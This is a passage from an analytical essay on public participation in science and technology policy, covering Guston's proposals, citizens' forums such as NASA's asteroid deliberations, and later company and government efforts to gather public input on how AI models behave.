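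Guston also counted how the public committee's members voted on every substance before them. Members from industry favored a less protective listing than the majority in 7 of their 41 votes, compared with 4 of 89 for academics. The only labor member favored a more protective listing than the majority in 3 of 21 votes. Guston suggested using such counts to check whether a committee has the balance the law requires. He called his analysis crude, and it can't show who was right about the chemicals. But voting records are better evidence of balance than members' employers and past testimony, which critics of the Bush administration's appointments had to rely on.

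A tally doesn't explain why members voted as they did, however. One member who voted to keep saccharin on the list reportedly said he probably wouldn't have voted to add it. He was putting the burden of proof on whoever wanted a change, which the criteria did not tell him to do. Others who voted to keep it thought their opponents were ignoring the rules, because the program's job was to decide whether saccharin could cause cancer, not whether people consumed enough of it to matter. Guston learned this from press reports and confidential interviews, but everyone could have known it if each member had published a sentence or two explaining their vote.

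Guston's essay does not consider that an administration wanting compliant advisers could use recorded votes to find them, or that scientists who know this might vote with their next appointment in mind. Voting is also a political act by Brown's definition. Guston responds to the general worry about voting by arguing that any panel has to settle disagreements somehow, and that experts who speak only through a consensus avoid individual responsibility. He is probably right when a panel's advice leads to regulation, since the companies and consumers affected have good reason to know how divided the experts were.

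### Citizens' panels

Guston's third proposal was for more "participatory technology assessment", in which lay people learn about a technology, discuss it and report their views. In a Danish consensus conference, the best-known form, organizers recruit a small group of citizens, give them background reading and let them question experts. The group then agrees on recommendations, which the Danish Board of Technology passes to parliament and the press. Sclove initiated the first American version, on telecommunications and the future of democracy, in 1997. Guston published an evaluation of its impact two years later.

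In March 2008 Guston's nanotechnology center at Arizona State University held the much larger National Citizens' Technology Forum, on technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as implants linking brains to computers. According to Hamlett, Cobb and Guston's *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2008), organizers at six universities from New Hampshire to California advertised for participants, turned away a few with conflicts of interest and paid the rest $500 each. The 74 participants received a 61-page briefing that outside reviewers had checked for balance. They met locally for a weekend, joined the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts, and met again for a weekend to write a report that everyone in their group could accept.

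All six groups were concerned about whether regulation would be effective. Some wanted a new agency and others a stronger FDA. Five groups wanted funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people. Participants also became less optimistic over the month. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, while the share who thought most scientists were confident of this rose from 92 to 96 percent. The participants were therefore not simply adopting what they took to be the scientists' opinion.

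Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, tested participants' knowledge with six factual questions and, in one version of the score, deducted points for confident wrong answers. He found that the forum produced informed opinions, and that participants left with more trust in others and more confidence in their ability to take part in politics. But he thought consensus conferences were not obviously better than cheaper methods. He had not randomly assigned some people to deliberate and others only to read the briefing, so he couldn't say how much of the change came from the discussion. The group was also politically unbalanced, with 44 percent Democrats and 9 percent Republicans. Only 11 Republicans had applied.

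The forum's influence on policy is much less evident. The forum had no formal or direct link to any policymaker's decision, according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, even though Congress had endorsed such panels in its nanotechnology law and the recruiters had told applicants that the aim was to produce recommendations for policymakers.

### NASA's asteroid forums

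In 2014 NASA was planning to bring an asteroid, or part of one, into orbit around the moon for astronauts to visit. It had to choose between capturing a whole asteroid about 10 meters across (option A) and taking a boulder from a much larger one (option B). NASA hired the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST), a group of universities, science museums and policy institutes like the one Sclove had proposed in 2010. ECAST (2015) lists Guston as the project's principal investigator.

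In *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mahmud Farooque of ECAST and Jason Kessler, who ran the NASA program that commissioned the work, describe day-long forums held in Phoenix and Boston that November. The organizers paid participants $100 and tried to avoid people with ties to the space program. They planned for 80 people in each city, but 98 came in Phoenix. Participants sat at tables of about eight with a facilitator and a note-taker, watched short videos and discussed how to detect asteroids, how to stop a dangerous one and which option NASA should choose. Participants preferred option B by 3 to 1, mainly because it would help develop technology for protecting the Earth. They also thought of twice as many plausible problems in governing planetary defense as the background material listed.

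NASA's managers received the results in December and chose option B in March 2015. Kessler says the forums were not among the formal criteria, though NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defense officer, did not consider them the deciding factor but thought they were "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". He had also expected the public to pick option B, which he considered the logical choice.

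NASA Watch's *NASA pays for decision making advice on a decision it already made* took a harsher view. The dates don't support its charge, since NASA announced its choice four months after the forums. But Johnson's account is only modest evidence that the forums influenced NASA, because the participants agreed with what he already thought. The evidence would be much stronger if they had preferred option A and NASA had followed them.

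Kessler's team also limited the forums to how to capture an asteroid, leaving out why, although scientists were divided on whether the mission was worth doing at all. Taming Complexity's blog post *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed* praises the forums but calls them an afterthought to an existing process. *Legacy of the Asteroid Redirect Robotic Mission (ARRM)* recounts that the mission ended in April 2017, partway through its design. NASA has not held another such assessment. Kessler believes the first one happened because his program had a budget, support from the top and a mandate to work with outsiders.

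Other agencies have sponsored forums since. *Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2017 forum where more than 70 Phoenix residents discussed how cities should deal with heat waves and other extreme weather, with state and local officials taking part. Farooque wrote in 2023 that some agencies had worked on a much larger scale than NASA but had not used the results in decisions about their programs. In June 2025 the Department of Energy sponsored a forum in Yuma, Arizona, on a fair process for choosing where to store spent nuclear fuel. That subject could be a better test of whether forums influence an agency's decisions, because people living near a proposed site will notice if the department ignores what it heard.

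### Whether learning is enough

Even supporters of public engagement worry about this record. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) concede that they and other advocates could be accused of promising too much. They discuss the suspicion that institutions hold dialogues to win trust for what they already plan to do. They also point out that most innovation happens in private companies, while engagement concentrates on universities and public bodies.

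Critics also argue that organizers put too much weight on agreement. Van Bouwel and Van Oudheusden (2017), in *Participation Beyond Consensus?*, draw on their involvement in such exercises to argue that the appeal to consensus makes conflict seem illegitimate. Guston is open to this criticism because he recommended that toxicologists vote, on the grounds that consensus hides disagreement, yet the organizers of the 2008 forum asked each group of citizens for a consensus report. The NASA forums, which reported how many people preferred each option, were closer to his advice.

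It is also unclear how many people want to take part. In *Thinking Like A Citizen* (Issues in Science and Technology), an analyst at the American Institute of Physics asked whether the public wants a say in the government's many technical decisions or whether experts have imagined this. Hamlett and colleagues concluded from the 2008 forum that average citizens want to be involved, but their evidence came from people who had answered an advertisement and received $500.

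Guston replied to doubts of this kind in *Participating Despite Questions* (2011), a commentary on a critique of a Flemish exercise. He argued that organizers had reason to be more confident, because the 2008 forum had combined intensive discussion with wide geographical reach, and its participants had learned a lot and changed some of their opinions. He also argued that learning should count as a result in its own right. In *Building the capacity for public engagement with science in the United States* (2014), he added that the forum had led to further work, including American participation in World Wide Views, the Danish Board of Technology's series of international citizen deliberations.

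The NASA project supports his point about capacity. ECAST had three days to answer the agency's call for ideas, and a group without experience of running forums would have struggled to propose one in that time. His point about learning is weaker, because a forum meant for learning can succeed without any official reading its report, and educating 74 people does little to democratize science advice. Guston seems to have recognized the problem. *Experiments in engagement* (Selin, Rawlings et al., 2017), which he co-wrote, acknowledges that engagement is often only weakly tied to the governance of science and suggests thinking of it as capacity building.

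Capacity outside government is of limited use if no agency asks for it. A Boise State University professor who had spent three years studying participatory assessment in federal agencies wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that such assessment was vulnerable to changes in political and administrative priorities. The professor recommended that agencies have permanent engagement offices with trained staff, separate from their communications offices. The work would then no longer depend on a single enthusiastic manager, which was Kessler's explanation for why the NASA forums were a one-off.

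Guston also made public engagement part of a broader framework called anticipatory governance, which CNS-ASU, his nanotechnology center, described as its major conceptual achievement. The framework combines foresight about where a technology might lead, engagement with the public, and integration, in which social scientists work with natural scientists during the research. Integration can influence technology without relying on officials, because researchers can change their own designs, as Wender's group hoped solar cell developers would.

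## Public input into AI development

Guston's 2004 essay in Issues in Science and Technology does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). He has since given a talk on AI and supervised research on it, but his curriculum vitae lists no set of proposals for AI like the six in the essay.

### Guston's links to the subject

On April 16, 2026, Guston spoke about AI at a Phoenix brewery, at an event run by Arizona Talks, a civic dialogue organization. ASU News summarizes the talk in *Guston's remarks on AI lead new salon format for Arizona Talks* (2026). Guston argued that however transformative people think AI might be, technologies result from human choices, and that they structure society much as laws do. He said afterwards that the evening was one contribution to a much wider and "urgent civic dialogue" that people need to hold about AI.

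The comparison with laws matters because people in a democracy expect a say in their laws. Guston had also made this comparison in October 2025, when, in ASU News' paraphrase, he suggested that democracies consider similar democratic practices for universities and institutions that create technology. AI companies fit that description, but the article doesn't say which practices he meant.

From December 2022 to September 2023, Guston also led a $100,000 Meta-funded project called "Responsible Innovation in Facebook/Meta". It is unclear from the title whether the work covered AI.

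Miles Brundage wrote much more about AI in his doctoral dissertation at Arizona State, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Guston chaired the committee, but the conclusions are Brundage's. Brundage examined how well people working on AI anticipated its effects, included those affected, questioned their own assumptions and changed course in response.

Brundage compared the inclusiveness of NASA's asteroid forums, where he had helped facilitate discussions in Phoenix, with that of the White House's 2016 workshops on AI, two of which he attended. NASA's participants received carefully prepared background material and discussed a real choice facing the agency. The White House workshops consisted largely of lectures and questions, and the speakers covered a fairly narrow range of possible futures. Brundage concluded that AI governance "needs to be much more effectively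 democratized", since AI affects almost everyone and very few people had been seriously involved. He warned that the forecasting methods he recommended could help a small group entrench its power if only that group used them.

### Who would have to agree

Most of Guston's proposals work through public research budgets or advice to government. But companies fund the most capable AI models and decide what to build and when to release it. Of the six proposals, only science shops were meant to offset private research spending, which Guston noted was already twice the public level in 2004.

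*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that democratization may be possible for small, specialized systems but is illusory for large language models, because building one takes so much organization, labor and energy that only powerful entities can do it. This is too strong when applied to using the models, since some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and other people can then run and modify them. The argument is more convincing about who decides to build a model.

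*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between democratizing AI's use, development, profits and governance. A free chatbot lets more people use AI but gives them no say in what the company builds next. Guston's proposals are mostly about governance, which Seger and colleagues consider the most important of the four because people can use it to settle trade-offs among the others.

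Guston has not adapted his six proposals to AI, but most of them have a plausible counterpart:

| Proposal from 2004 | Possible counterpart for AI | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Extended peer review | Lay reviewers for public AI research grants | A funding agency's decision; for a company's own projects, its consent or a new law |
| Science shops | University groups that test AI systems local people are worried about | Funding, and access to the systems |
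| ELSI research | A share of public AI budgets for studying social effects | Action by Congress; a new law to reach private spending |
| Office of Technology Assessment | AI assessments by GAO | No new agency, but cooperation from companies on unreleased models |
| Rules for expert panels | Recorded votes and stated standards of proof on AI advisory panels | An agency's decision; company consent for internal reviews |
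| Citizens' panels | Citizens' assemblies on AI | Nobody's permission to hold one; a law or a promise to make anyone respond |

The government could do much of this without the companies. It would then influence public research and official advice, but the companies would still make the main decisions about frontier models.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Two leading AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own on Polis, an online platform.

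Anthropic trains its models on a list of principles it calls a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned the public's rules into an alternative constitution and trained a model on it. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay for the California Law Review's website, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) reports that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did equally well on language and reasoning tests. The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

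Abiri points out that two lists that overlap by half also differ by half. But a principle that appears on only one list may not contradict anything on the other, so the public did not necessarily disagree with half of Anthropic's principles.

The participants could shape an experimental model, but Anthropic did not have to use their rules in its products or explain why if it didn't. In January 2026 the company published a new, 79-page constitution. Abiri says it never mentions the experiment and incorporates none of its lessons. Anthropic could have drawn on the experiment without crediting it, but someone who voted in 2023 could not tell from the new document whether their vote had made any difference.

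The exercise was fairly accessible by Guston's principles to the Americans invited, though people in dozens of other countries also use Claude. It was also transparent, because Anthropic published the public's rules and explained how it had collected them. It did badly on accountability. Abiri makes a similar criticism of the 2026 constitution, arguing that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs.

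Even a constitution written entirely by the public would have had limited reach. Anthropic's 2026 constitution covers its general-access models, and the company told TIME that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Abiri notes that these limits came from Anthropic's contract and argues that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions.

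### OpenAI's 2025 survey

OpenAI issued its own call for "democratic inputs to AI" in 2023. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) says both companies' projects engage more deeply with the meaning of democracy than most work in the field, but fail to critically examine power and control. OpenAI then ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it mentions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

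OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to comment on the Model Spec itself, but had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec.

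The participants and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it looks, because some of it may come from the model's earlier training and not from the Spec's wording. OpenAI concedes that it had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec.

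OpenAI's researchers used a model to help turn the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They weighed what participants wanted against safety policy, product plans and risks such as mass manipulation, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. Nobody checked with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

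This exercise had a clearer route into a product than Anthropic's, since OpenAI said it would put the adopted changes into the next version of the Spec. It was also more accessible to people outside the United States, and OpenAI released the data and discussed the limitations at length. But the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to adopt, which is hard to reconcile with its opening statement that no single institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its concerns about the method, and it says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

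Both companies asked for public input on how a model should answer people, but not on whether to train a more capable one or when to release it. NASA similarly asked the public how to capture an asteroid, but not why it should.

### Government consultations

Governments can ask the public such questions without a company's permission. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied how three governments asked for comments on AI. They recorded who responded, what background material each government provided, how widely it advertised the request, and whether it showed that it had used the comments. They placed each country on a scale from informing members of the public to letting them make the final decision.

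Australia received 510 submissions in 2023 on a discussion paper about responsible AI. The United States received 326 comments in early 2024 on models with openly available weights, and Colombia received 73 on a draft AI roadmap. Aaronson and Moreno credited all three governments with informing the public, consulting it and acknowledging its input, but rated none of them "responsive".

Colombia's process was the weakest. It gave people just over a week to comment, and its announcements did not include the draft, which one respondent had trouble finding. More than half the responses came from academics. The government published the final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft and no sign of what had changed. The science ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and incorporated relevant ones.

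The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, which would put off most people without a professional interest. Its head claimed to have "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation when the comment period still had six days to run, according to the dates Aaronson and Moreno give. The agency's final report did not show how the comments had influenced it.

Australia did much better. Its officials took comments for two months and held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Five months later they published a response that linked concerns to actions, replied to particular submissions and announced a temporary expert group on rules for AI. Aaronson and Moreno still gave Australia the same rating as Colombia, because they judged that none of the governments had really changed its policies. That seems harsh, and the shared rating obscures the most useful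 comparison in their study. By Guston's standards, Australia was reasonably transparent and at least partly accountable.

Aaronson and Moreno's standard for turnout is also too demanding. They stress that less than 1 percent of each population responded, but the roughly half a million responses to the 2026 US grant rule also amount to less than 1 percent of the US population. A government can also read a comment carefully and have good reasons to reject it. But the study does show that commenters in the United States and Colombia could not find out whether this had happened. People seem to expect little from commenting. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32 percent of citizens in its member countries think a government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

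### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems because organizers recruit a cross-section of the public and give it time to learn. In November 2025, the Swiss technical university EPFL and the University of Geneva held one for French-speaking Switzerland. Forty citizens produced 20 proposals, and the organizers also surveyed 734 residents, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The report is public, so the exercise was transparent, and the 40 citizens had more chance to shape the wording than OpenAI's participants did. But the universities that ran it can only try to persuade governments and companies to act on the proposals.

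A parliament could give a citizens' assembly more weight by sponsoring it. An Irish parliamentary committee included a citizens' assembly on AI among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee had to repeat the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

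### The case against democratizing AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI does not create the need for legitimacy that this demand assumes. He also argues that broad participation duplicates existing institutions, causes injustice by using a lot of resources, is morally shortsighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

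The first objection is stronger for some uses of AI than others. People usually expect democratic legitimacy from bodies that can coerce them, and nobody has to use a particular chatbot. But families can't opt out when US agencies use AI to help decide who receives food assistance and whether to remove children from their homes, two uses that *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out.

Himmelreich could reply that such agencies already answer to elected officials, which is his point about duplication. The American and Colombian consultations suggest the existing channels work poorly, but that could be a reason to repair them before adding new ones. Guston would probably agree with some of this, since a technology assessment office and clear rules for expert panels would improve existing government. He and Himmelreich differ mainly over citizens' panels and lay reviewers.

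In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues identify eight arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but that they consider misconceptions. They allow that democratizing AI may still have drawbacks.

Whether Himmelreich is right also depends on why one wants public input. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates two kinds of reasons for preferring public input to expert control. One is that experts may produce worse results, for example by increasing inequality. The other is that imposing values on people is wrong even if the results are good. The lower bias of Anthropic's publicly guided model is some evidence for the first. Surveys do little to address the second, because a company that consults people and then decides for itself is still choosing the values.

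### Speed

Public deliberation may also be too slow for AI. Valdivia and Guston (2015) raised a similar concern in *Responsible innovation*, writing that technology was advancing at "breakneck speed" while the institutions governing it struggled to keep up. OpenAI's survey illustrates the problem, because the sample answers predated a change in OpenAI's safety training and no longer matched how its current models behaved.

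But the disagreements in that survey, such as how a chatbot should handle politics or sex, will outlast any one model. Rushing can also make a consultation worthless. Colombia's was the fastest of the three that Aaronson and Moreno studied and gave the public the least chance to contribute. A University of Edinburgh report recommends that the British government create a standing assembly, which would save the time needed to set up a new one for each question.

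The political theorist Hélène Landemore rejects the assumption that the public has to keep up with AI companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argues that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity could slow AI down. She wants the assembly to be independent of AI companies and national governments. That would protect it from pressure, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions, because an assembly can't stop a company from training a model.

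### Legitimacy without power

Critics also worry that company-run exercises let companies look democratic while keeping all the power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which supports such exercises, argues that democratic processes are increasingly valuable to companies because they create legitimacy and public support, and that they cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact, an antitrust breakup or a loss of public trust. A company that adopts them for those reasons has little incentive to let the public make a decision that would be expensive for the company.

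Governments can do the same thing. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that participatory AI governance has become very good at documenting what communities want but does not let those wishes constrain institutions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give the public. The paper places user surveys and one-off consultations in the middle of the ladder, as tokenism, unless people have enforceable rights to influence the result. Both company exercises are tokenistic by this standard.

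*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a partial answer, a framework for rating organizations by how far they have handed particular decisions to a democratic process. The framework would at least make it harder for an organization to claim that it shares power with the public when it has only run a survey. A company could go further and promise in advance to follow the public's decision on certain questions, but it could withdraw the promise when it became inconvenient.

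Abiri wants public institutions to hold the authority, with citizens helping to write the principles that developers must use in training, which would require new laws. A more modest law could require developers to answer each recommendation from an independent citizens' assembly in writing, much as Australia's government answered some of its submissions. Companies would still make the decisions, but the public would know which recommendations they had rejected and why.
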